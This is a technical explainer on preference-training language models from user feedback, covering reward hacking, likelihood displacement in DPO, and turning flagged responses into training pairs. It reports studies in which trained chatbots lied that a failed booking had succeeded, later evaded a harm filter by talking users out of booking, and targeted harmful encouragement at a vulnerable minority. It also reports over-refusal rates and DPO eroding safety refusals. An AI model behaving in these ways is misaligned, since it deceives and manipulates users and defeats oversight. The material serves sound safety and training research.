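The twelfth version failed when Meta tested it on users. Engagement depth (how much active users engaged) fell by 2.9%, although the previous version had raised it by 18.2%. Engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) barely changed. Yet a reward model trained on user traffic rated the new version's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for a typical successful version. A reward model trained on internal conversations rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

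Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning, and they try to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at about 60%. This failure is stronger evidence of the risk of optimising any learned score too hard than of a problem specific to thumbs ratings. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of success, because a character that makes a lonely person talk for longer would count as an improvement.

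After this failure and the biases it had found, the team stopped using predicted user behaviour as a direct reward and used it only to help rank candidate responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the top-ranked one becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning if its score is high enough.

Ranking limits how much one round of training can exaggerate a habit. If 1% of candidates contain a needless farewell, picking the best of four can raise that share to at most 3.9%, even if farewells always score highest. The experiment with love reactions also used best-of-four selection, but repeated it over about 10,000 training steps, so small increases could build up. A team that ranks new candidates for every version should watch for this build-up.

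Nie and colleagues describe DPO's role in this project as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, and say it works well for that purpose. For example, the model often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. New SFT and DPO data, together with extra preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias towards English, cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5%. This fault suits preference pairs because a reviewer can easily recognise it and supply a clearly better response.

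The Meta team also found that a model can pick up unwanted style from the conversation history in its prompts. The team removed every emoji from responses before scoring them, so emojis could not affect the reward model's scores. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model copied the style of earlier messages. Anyone using chat logs as prompts should check the conversation history as well as the two responses.

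### Manipulation of a small minority

A model that can recognise which users reward bad behaviour could, in principle, learn to behave badly only with them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users and supply the ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds with KTO, which learns from single ratings, and collected new conversations after each round.

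In one setting, users discussed personal problems such as substance abuse with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to continue the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to everyone else.

Encouraging every user displeases 98% of them, and encouraging none displeases the other 2%, so training on user approval rewards a model that can tell the two groups apart. In this setting, the users' background descriptions contained clues about who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not explicitly say that a user was gullible.

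Another simulation gave the chatbot a booking tool that always failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Filtering often reduced harm in other settings, though no filter worked best in every setting.

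Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which could have given false reassurance. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training, and in the therapy setting with a 2% minority, they matched the original model's. A test that averages over general prompts can easily miss behaviour that appears only with a few kinds of user.

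The simulation has serious limits. All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them gullible, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable. The study also doesn't show how often such targeting would arise in a real product. In a setting about advice on risky actions, simulated users who chose the harmful action enjoyed it, which the researchers call unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, although similar problems appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

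The result may still carry over to DPO, since the incentive comes from the ratings and not from KTO's loss. Williams and colleagues saw similar results in early tests of another training method. If vulnerable users consistently preferred the encouraging response in each pair, DPO would train the model to give those users encouraging responses. A single round of training on a fixed dataset would probably give the model less opportunity to learn such tactics than repeated rounds with fresh feedback.

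### When users rate a refusal

Ratings of refusals need care because users may dislike a correct refusal. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Praise can be misleading too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of chat logs and found that users tended to praise the model when it complied with improper requests. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts.

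Refusals were not a major cause of complaints, however. They made up less than 3% of responses in both collections and were about as common before praise as before complaints. These few refusals can still matter a great deal in training, because labeling a correct refusal as bad teaches the model to help with a request it should decline.

Some complaints about refusals are justified. In early versions of Meta's character model, more than 20% of responses in tests on user traffic were needless refusals, and the rate fell below 5% in later versions. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether a refusal was needless or correct, so a reviewer who knows the policy should first decide whether the model should have refused. If it should have, the team should not use the refusal as the rejected response just because the user disliked it. The team can still pair a curt refusal with a clearer, more helpful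 one.

### What user feedback is good for

Users know what they wanted and can often tell whether an answer helped. They also provide more feedback than any annotation budget could buy. If a service sends 100 million responses a day and only 0.1% of them receive a heart, it would still collect 100,000 hearts daily.

The feedback is also somewhat related to whether new users return. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point rise in a new user's love reaction rate went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same rise in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These are correlations: people who already like a product may both click more and return more often, and returning doesn't prove that the answers were good.

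Across ten model versions, the average scores from Han and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of love reactions in live tests. The reward model can therefore help spot a likely drop in user satisfaction before release. Its scores don't measure accuracy or safety, and Han and colleagues recommend using it alongside separate checks for both.

Single ratings can also train a reward model to compare responses. In a test on Anthropic's public helpfulness data, Han and colleagues kept only one response from each preference pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. As in the KTO tests, though, the labels came from pairwise comparisons and lacked most of the biases of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

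### Feedback in follow-up messages

Users often explain what they want in their next message, even when they never rate a response. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify messages from more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request with added feedback or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

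They turned this feedback into DPO pairs. A model rewrote its original response after seeing the user's next message. The rewrite became the chosen response, and the original became the rejected one. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original and found that quality filtering was essential. In a separate test, simulated users pointed out errors in mathematical solutions without correcting them. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

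Complaints may be more useful than praise because there are more of them. DRIFT, by Wang and colleagues, found dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in about 5%. It ran DPO with responses users disliked as rejected and new responses from the model as chosen. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. When it instead used responses users liked as chosen and new responses from the model as rejected, the score fell to 37.9.

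The drop may have happened because the praised responses came from older ChatGPT models, and training on them moved a newer model towards weaker writing. It therefore doesn't prove that praise is a bad signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. In that paper, SFT on responses from the same dataset lowered a small Qwen model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9.

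Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that needs no preference pairs. It compares the probability the model gives each token in a response with and without the user's next message in context. If a user asks for a yes or no and then complains about extra words, those words become less likely once the complaint is in context, so training reduces their probability. Training on real conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3 to 51.9. The researchers warn that users' follow-ups can also encourage evasive, misleading or policy-violating answers, and that the method cannot distinguish good feedback from malicious feedback.

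Other results are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in conversations where people had labelled every user turn. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. They also compared new responses written with and without the user's complaint. The version that used the complaint won only 48% of comparisons, even when the reward model judging them could see the complaint. Training with KTO on positive and negative feedback from one collection raised one model's WildBench score and lowered another's.

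Some researchers are looking for signals that don't require users to send a message. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 paid workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where they looked. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. However, attention doesn't measure the quality of a response, and few users would expect a chatbot to track their eye movements.

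### Safeguards for training on user feedback

The evidence supports using clicks and complaints to find responses worth reviewing, but using them as labels calls for much more caution. A response that gets a thumbs-down can go to a reviewer, who compares it with an alternative and supplies the label.

When checking every pair is too expensive, the team can rank candidates partly by user feedback, as long as those candidates already meet its standards for accuracy and safety. Trained reviewers' judgements should remain the main signal. The Meta experiments also support trying several weights for the user signal and choosing a moderate one, even if a higher weight brings more positive reactions. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest a stricter design that optimizes for love reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high.

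Before training, the team should compare how often praise, agreement, emojis, farewells and clarifying questions appear in chosen and rejected responses. A large imbalance may have a good explanation, but someone should read examples to find out. During training, the team should also track these features in new responses, along with a second measure that does not come from the same users or reward model.

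Filtering out harmful examples is worthwhile, but the booking experiment shows that a model can learn tactics the filter doesn't catch. Reviewers should read conversations from the same kinds of users and tasks that supplied the training data, including small groups whose results an average would hide. For advice about health, money or relationships, asking users again after a few days would show whether they still approve of the advice after acting on it.

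## What a rejected response does during training

When DPO makes a rejected response less likely, other responses must become more likely. These may include the chosen response, another good response, or something worse than either.

The DPO loss doesn't determine which of these happens, and the chosen response often loses probability too, which is called likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

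### Pushing down a single response

A language model computes a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of the rejected one. The step lowers the rejected response's score by 1 minus its probability and raises each other response's score by that response's probability.

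| Response | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rejected response | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |
| Third response | 0.85 | +0.85 | 0.94 |

The rejected response's probability falls by only 0.04, but the third response's rises by 0.09. The difference comes from the good answer, which loses about half its probability even though nobody marked it as bad. The third response gains the most because it was already the most likely.

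Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in 2024. It is worse when the model would rarely have written the rejected response anyway, as the same calculation shows with different starting probabilities:

| Rejected response | Good answer | Third response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| 0.001 → 0.0002 | 0.10 → 0.048 | 0.899 → 0.952 |

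When the rejected response is the model's usual answer, lowering its probability raises the probability of both alternatives. When the rejected response has a probability of only 0.001, lowering it frees almost no probability, yet the good answer still loses more than half of its own. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a similar simplified model and notes that several of the simplified model's effects also appear when developers fine-tune real language models.

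### Why the paired step cancels the effect

DPO pushes the chosen response up in the same step. Write **p** for the list of current probabilities, and **e**_c and **e**_r for lists with a 1 in the position of the chosen or rejected response and 0 elsewhere. The combined change in scores is

$$(\mathbf{e}_c - \mathbf{p}) - (\mathbf{e}_r - \mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{e}_c - \mathbf{e}_r$$

The terms in **p**, which caused the squeezing, cancel. In the first example, the good answer's score rises by 1, the rejected response's score falls by 1, and the third score stays the same. The probabilities become 0.24, 0.02 and 0.75, so the good answer more than doubles. (This leaves out the factor β*w* from the DPO gradient, which scales both halves equally.)

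*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the chosen response never loses probability when there is one prompt, each response is a single token, and each token's score can move freely. Real models compute every score from the same weights, so an update meant for one response also changes the scores of others. Displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability, depends on this sharing.

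### Similar responses move together

Sharing parameters between responses can cause problems. For example, suppose a tiny model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and training can change only one number, which controls how negative the answer is. Increasing that number by 1 lowers the score of "Yes" by 1 and raises the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 3.

Now train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The only way to widen the gap is to make the model less negative. Lowering the number by 0.5 has this effect:

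| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.72 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | −1.5 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +0.5 | 0.25 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 8 to about 22, so the DPO loss falls as intended. But "No" has become less likely, and the probability of the opposite answer has more than doubled.

In a full model, each word also has its own adjustable values, which tend to raise the chosen word's probability. Whether that probability rises or falls overall depends on which influence is stronger. Razin and colleagues show that it falls more when the model represents the chosen and rejected words similarly, and that the words that gain most are those whose representations align with the difference between the two.

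They tested this on real models with prompts asking whether the model would make a particular statement. After a short SFT stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, and repeated this with different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during each run, averaged across runs.

| Model | Preference | Largest fall | Words that gained |
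|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and other forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

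When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" without a capital letter. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

The reversals were often temporary. In the OLMo runs with "No" as the preferred response and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 the largest gains were in forms of "no". An ordinary DPO run, however, may use each pair only once or twice and could stop before the model recovers.

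### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same researchers then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

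| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the researchers saw similar drops on held-out prompts. The experiment used no helpfulness data, so the drops were not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One pair contained two almost identical refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training, Llama wrote the email. Lowering the probability of one refusal had made other refusals less likely too, much as lowering the probability of "Never" made "No" less likely. Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal also lowered refusal rates.

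The experiment used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, so a lower rate might do less damage. Even so, a team that uses pairs in which a more helpful refusal is preferred to a curt one, to improve the model's tone, should check that the model still refuses after training. The team can also include pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer.

### Finding similar pairs before training

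Razin and colleagues derived a score for finding risky pairs, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). A hidden embedding is the list of numbers a model computes internally just before it predicts a token. Averaging these lists over a response gives *h̄_c* for the chosen response and *h̄_r* for the rejected one. The length-normalised score is

$$\text{CHES} = \bar h_c \cdot \bar h_r - \lVert \bar h_c \rVert^2$$

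The first term is large when the two averages point the same way. The second subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. If *h̄_c* is (3, 1), an *h̄_r* of (3, 0) gives a score of 9 − 10 = −1, while an *h̄_r* of (0, 3) gives 3 − 10 = −7. The first pair is more similar, so it is more likely to cause displacement.

The original version uses sums instead of averages, which tends to give high scores to pairs with a long rejected response. Filtering by these scores could therefore introduce a length bias. Both versions take one pass through the data and require no training.

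To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a general chat dataset, UltraFeedback, grouped by similarity. The higher a group's CHES score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the least similar group it rose. The model can represent two responses similarly even when they share few words, and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement.

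The refusal experiment used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, about 18 pairs. The table compares this filtering with adding a supervised term to the loss, and with replacing the data with pairs in which a human-labelled refusal is preferred to a human-labelled non-refusal.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
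|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering gave better behaviour than the supervised term, even though the chosen responses still lost probability. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals drop again. Training on the human-labelled data used a lower learning rate, so that row is not directly comparable with the others.

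Discarding 85% to 95% of a dataset is a serious drawback outside safety training, and some researchers argue that it wastes information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but controls how training uses them, and reports better results than with two common changes to the loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that such pairs can be informative even if they don't suit a loss based on margins. A simpler compromise for refusals is to drop pairs in which both responses are of the same type, since those tended to have the highest scores.

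### Unlikely negatives in long responses

Displacement has another explanation besides similarity. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, argues that the squeezing effect survives in long responses because the push up on the chosen response only partly cancels the push down on the rejected one in the paired step. Suppose the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't". The model predicts the first token of both from the same context, the prompt. After the texts diverge, it predicts each response's tokens from a different context, and the push down on the rejected response no longer has a matching push up from the chosen one.

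Ren tested this with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one. Training on positive sequences alone made its predictions flatter. Adding equally strong negative sequences made them more peaked, because the negatives kept moving probability to tokens that were already likely.

The same pattern appeared in real training runs. During DPO, probabilities fell for almost every response Ren tracked, including random sentences unrelated to the data. The exception was a sequence made of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response, which became steadily more probable. Some of the resulting models repeated themselves, including one that kept thanking the user.

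The two explanations suggest different precautions. Razin's results favour pairs whose responses are clearly different, while Ren's analysis favours rejected responses that the model would plausibly write. A pair of clearly different responses sampled from the current model satisfies both.

Sampling responses from the current model is not enough by itself. The refusal experiment did this and still failed because most of its pairs were too similar. With old logs, the risk is that the current model almost never writes the response flagged from an earlier model, so lowering its probability further brings little benefit and more squeezing. Comparing the response's log-probability per token under the current model with that of newly sampled responses shows how unlikely it is.

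### Why the rejected response can dominate

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) explains the imbalance by the slope of the logarithm, which gets steeper as a probability approaches zero. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, a small absolute change in the rejected probability affects the loss four times as much as the same change in the chosen one. If the rejected probability then falls to 0.01, the ratio becomes 40. The loss can approach zero as the rejected probability does, whatever happens to the chosen response, as long as it keeps some probability.

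In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument and say that the gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected probability approaches zero. This overstates the effect on the model's scores, because a very small probability also responds weakly to a change in score. For a single token, the two effects combine to give a push proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so the push on a rejected token is bounded but doesn't fade as the token becomes rare. The push is proportional to 0.99 for a rejected token with a probability of 0.01, and to 0.1 for a chosen token with a probability of 0.9.

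The weight *w* in the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but slowly at a typical beta. If beta is 0.1 and the rejected response has become 22,000 times less likely while the chosen one is as likely as before, the margin is only 1 and the weight is 0.27, more than half its starting value of 0.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same problem in models that process images and text, where easily recognised negatives keep a disproportionate influence even after the loss is small.

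Removing the rejected term entirely would be excessive. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of the chosen and rejected terms and suggests that the rejected term may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. Later in training, the rejected term began to help on data unlike the training set.

### Changes to the loss

The simplest change adds a supervised term on the chosen response:

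$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term with weight α raises the pull on the chosen response from β*w* to β*w* + α. With the common settings of 0.1 for β and 1 for α, the SFT term starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's pull, and its share grows as *w* shrinks. Training can then become mostly SFT, which is a risk unless the chosen answers are better than the model's own. Xiao and colleagues say that supervised terms prevent collapse on mathematics but do poorly on chat benchmarks. A team should try several values of α, including some well below 1.

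DPO-Positive leaves the loss alone until the chosen response falls below its reference probability, then adds a penalty. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as a response to DPO's poor results on pairs that differ by only a few edits. Its margin is

$$m = \beta\big[\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_c)\big]$$

where Δ_c and Δ_r are the changes in log-probability since training began. Take the earlier example in which the chosen response has fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 10, which gives ordinary DPO a loss of 0.474 at a beta of 0.1. With λ set to 50, the margin becomes −24.5 and the loss 24.5, so the update strongly favours restoring the chosen response. Once it is back at its reference probability, the penalty disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO again.

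Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's current probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. InfoPO, from Xiao and colleagues, uses a different loss with a similar effect. The table compares the push on the rejected response with the push on the chosen one, using an equal mixture for Bounded-DPO:

| Rejected probability, relative to the reference | DPO | Bounded-DPO | InfoPO |
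|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both methods therefore almost stop lowering the rejected response's probability once it has fallen a hundredfold. With an equal mixture and a single pair, Bounded-DPO also guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability, provided the loss falls at every step. This guarantee doesn't hold for each pair in a large dataset. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, InfoPO reduced the fall in the chosen response's probability but didn't eliminate it.

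Cho and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters to compare four losses on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
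| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO has the best result in every column, but each configuration had only one run, and IFEval has 541 prompts. Differences of one or two points on IFEval could easily be chance.

The losses differed more clearly in how they changed the model. In a run that repeated 1% of the dataset 100 times, ordinary DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. The other three losses raised the chosen response's probability and lowered the rejected one's. The supervised term pushed the chosen probability towards 100% and moved the model far from its reference, while DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO kept it close. This much repetition exaggerates what would happen in normal training.

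### Making the negatives more likely first

Ren proposes a remedy that works without changing the loss: running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO pushes them down. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred this version to a model that had SFT on chosen responses only.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
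|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, as expected, but better after DPO. It is a poor choice for flagged responses because it teaches the model to write them and relies on DPO to reverse this. Ren warns about this and suggests running SFT on a variety of acceptable alternatives instead.

For most teams, the data is the best place to start. Removing near-identical pairs and sampling new negatives from the current model address the likely causes without a new loss. If the chosen responses still lose probability and the model's answers get worse, adding a small supervised term is the easiest change to try, if the chosen answers are good. DPO-Positive or a bounded loss makes more sense when the model should stay close to its reference.

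### When a falling chosen probability is harmless

A specific text can become less likely while the model gets better at the task. If a model learns to express the same good answer in more ways, each version may lose probability. In the one-word experiment, the probability of "Yes" from Llama fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" replaced it, so the answer was effectively unchanged.

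Some decline is expected. The average change in log-probability over responses sampled from the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. If the chosen responses are typical of what the reference model writes, as they often are after SFT on the same data, almost any change to the model will tend to make them less likely. But a decline is not inevitable, and Razin's least similar pairs gained probability. The argument covers the average over everything the reference model could write, not every particular set of chosen responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that some researchers have nonetheless concluded from it that a decline is inevitable.

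Whether displacement does harm depends more on the task than on how far the probability falls. An open-ended request has many good answers, so the lost probability may well go to another good one. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so nearly any displacement is harmful. Safety training needs particular care because the lost probability can go to harmful answers.

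### What to log during training

The loss, the margin and the share of correctly ordered pairs can all improve while the model gets worse, so they are not enough. The table lists more useful measurements. A team should record each one before training as a baseline.

| Reading | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, logged separately | Both fall steadily, on held-out pairs as well |
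| Combined probability of the two responses | It keeps falling, so probability is moving to responses outside the data |
| Log-probability of the model's favourite tokens along the chosen response | It rises while the chosen response falls |
| Log-probability of other good answers to the same prompts | It falls along with the rejected responses |
| Divergence from the reference model | It rises quickly without better answers |
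| New responses to a fixed set of prompts | Repetition, reversed answers or fewer correct refusals |

Several of these readings come from calculations that training already performs. This function takes the scores for a batch of responses and returns three of them:

```python
import torch

def readings(logits, tokens, mask, ref_logprob):
    """logits[:, i] predicts tokens[:, i]; mask is 1 for response tokens."""
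    logp = torch.log_softmax(logits.float(), dim=-1)
    own = logp.gather(-1, tokens.unsqueeze(-1)).squeeze(-1)
    favourite = logp.max(dim=-1).values
    return {
        "change": (own * mask).sum(-1) - ref_logprob,
        "favourite": (favourite * mask).sum(-1),
        "lowest_token": own.masked_fill(mask == 0, 0.0).min(-1).values,
    }
```

The lowest token log-probability is worth logging because an average can hide a large drop on a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that displacement concentrates on outlier tokens. If a chosen response has lost 20 in log-probability, the loss may be harmless when it is spread over 200 tokens, but a large loss on the word "cannot" in a refusal is a reason to stop training.

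No single threshold for the drop in log-probability separates safe runs from unsafe ones. In the refusal experiment, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by about 46 in a run that improved Gemma and by about 48 in one that badly damaged Llama. When probabilities fall, the team should therefore read new responses from the latest checkpoint. If those responses have become worse, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint, inspect the pairs with the highest similarity scores and the least likely negatives, and try again with a lower learning rate.

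## Selecting flagged responses as negatives and what the model learns from them

A flag shows that someone objected to a response, which makes flagged responses appealing as negatives. But flags don't include a better answer, they often come without a reason, and many are mistaken. What the model learns from a flagged response depends on why someone flagged it and which response the team pairs with it.

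### Who flags a response, and why

Users can notice failures that others miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the user discovered the fault only after running the macro and losing all the data. But users also flag correct answers they dislike, including valid refusals, and miss false claims they can't check.

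Trained reviewers can apply a written policy, but they are slow and often lack the user's context. Classifiers can check every response, but they may flag a good answer, such as one to a nurse's question about overdoses, because of its topic or a keyword.

Sheahan tested another kind of automatic flag at OpenAI, using reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. A worsening mood therefore helps find violations, but it is a poor label for them. If 3% of other conversations contained a violation, about 94% of those with a worsening mood would contain none. Sheahan used mood only to choose conversations for closer inspection.

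The reason for a flag matters more than its source, because it determines what the chosen response should change. In this table, the rude example is invented and the others come from Sheahan's cases:

| Reason | Example | What the chosen response should change |
|---|---|---|
| False | Naming the wrong earthquake and insisting on it when the user objects | The facts, or how certain the answer sounds |
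| Harmful | Step-by-step advice on making a girl cry | The harmful part, while still helping with the user's underlying problem |
| Rude | A correct answer that mocks the question | The tone only |
| Disliked | Ending eight messages in a row with the same offer of more help | The habit, if reviewers agree that it is a fault |

A single "bad" label mixes these lessons. If most flagged responses in a file are harmful and most chosen ones are refusals, a few flagged for factual errors may teach the model to refuse factual questions.

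### How often a flag is right

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's responses are bad. The flags catch 70% of the bad responses, but also 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 responses, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 115 flagged responses (61%) are bad. Of the 885 unflagged responses, 30 (3.4%) are bad, and some of those 30 may end up as chosen responses.

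In general, if a share *b* of responses is bad, and the flags catch a share *s* of the bad ones and a share *f* of the good ones, then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

The result depends heavily on *b*. If only 1% of responses are bad, the same flags are correct 12% of the time. A classifier that works well on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad responses can therefore be wrong about most of what it flags in a live product.

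Suppose the team pairs each flagged response with an unflagged response to the same prompt, and nobody reads either. If the errors are independent, 59% of the pairs have a good chosen response and a bad rejected one. In 38% of pairs both responses are good, in 2% both are bad, and in 1% the label is backwards. Real errors are not independent, because bad responses cluster on difficult prompts, so the share of pairs with two bad responses is probably higher than 2%.

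The 38% figure is the most worrying because losses that allow for noise assume errors are random, but false flags usually follow a pattern. If a classifier reacts to the word "attack", good answers about network security will repeatedly appear as rejected responses, and the model may learn to avoid the subject.

Review removes most of these errors. If a reviewer confirms 90% of the bad flagged responses and wrongly confirms 10% of the good ones, 63 bad responses and about 5 good ones would remain, which raises the share of correct flags to 93%. Reviewing flags doesn't find the 30 bad responses that nobody flagged, so the team should also read a random sample of unflagged responses to estimate how many are bad. At the rate in this example, a sample of 500 would contain about 17 bad ones.

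### From a flag to a preference pair

The reviewer needs the full context and the policy that applied at the time. Mixing some unflagged responses into the queue helps, because a reviewer who knows that every item was flagged may start to assume that every item is bad. If the reviewer confirms the flag, the record should include the reason and the sentence or action at fault.

The team then needs a preferred response to pair with the flagged one. It can sample one from the model or, if every sample repeats the fault, have an editor correct the flagged response. Someone should check the preferred response as carefully as the flag, since training will usually favour it.

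The next set of pairs uses harmless look-alikes, prompts that resemble the flagged one but deserve a direct answer. In these pairs, the helpful answer is the chosen response and a needless refusal is the rejected one. Refusals then appear as both chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, so the model can't lower its loss just by becoming more likely to refuse.

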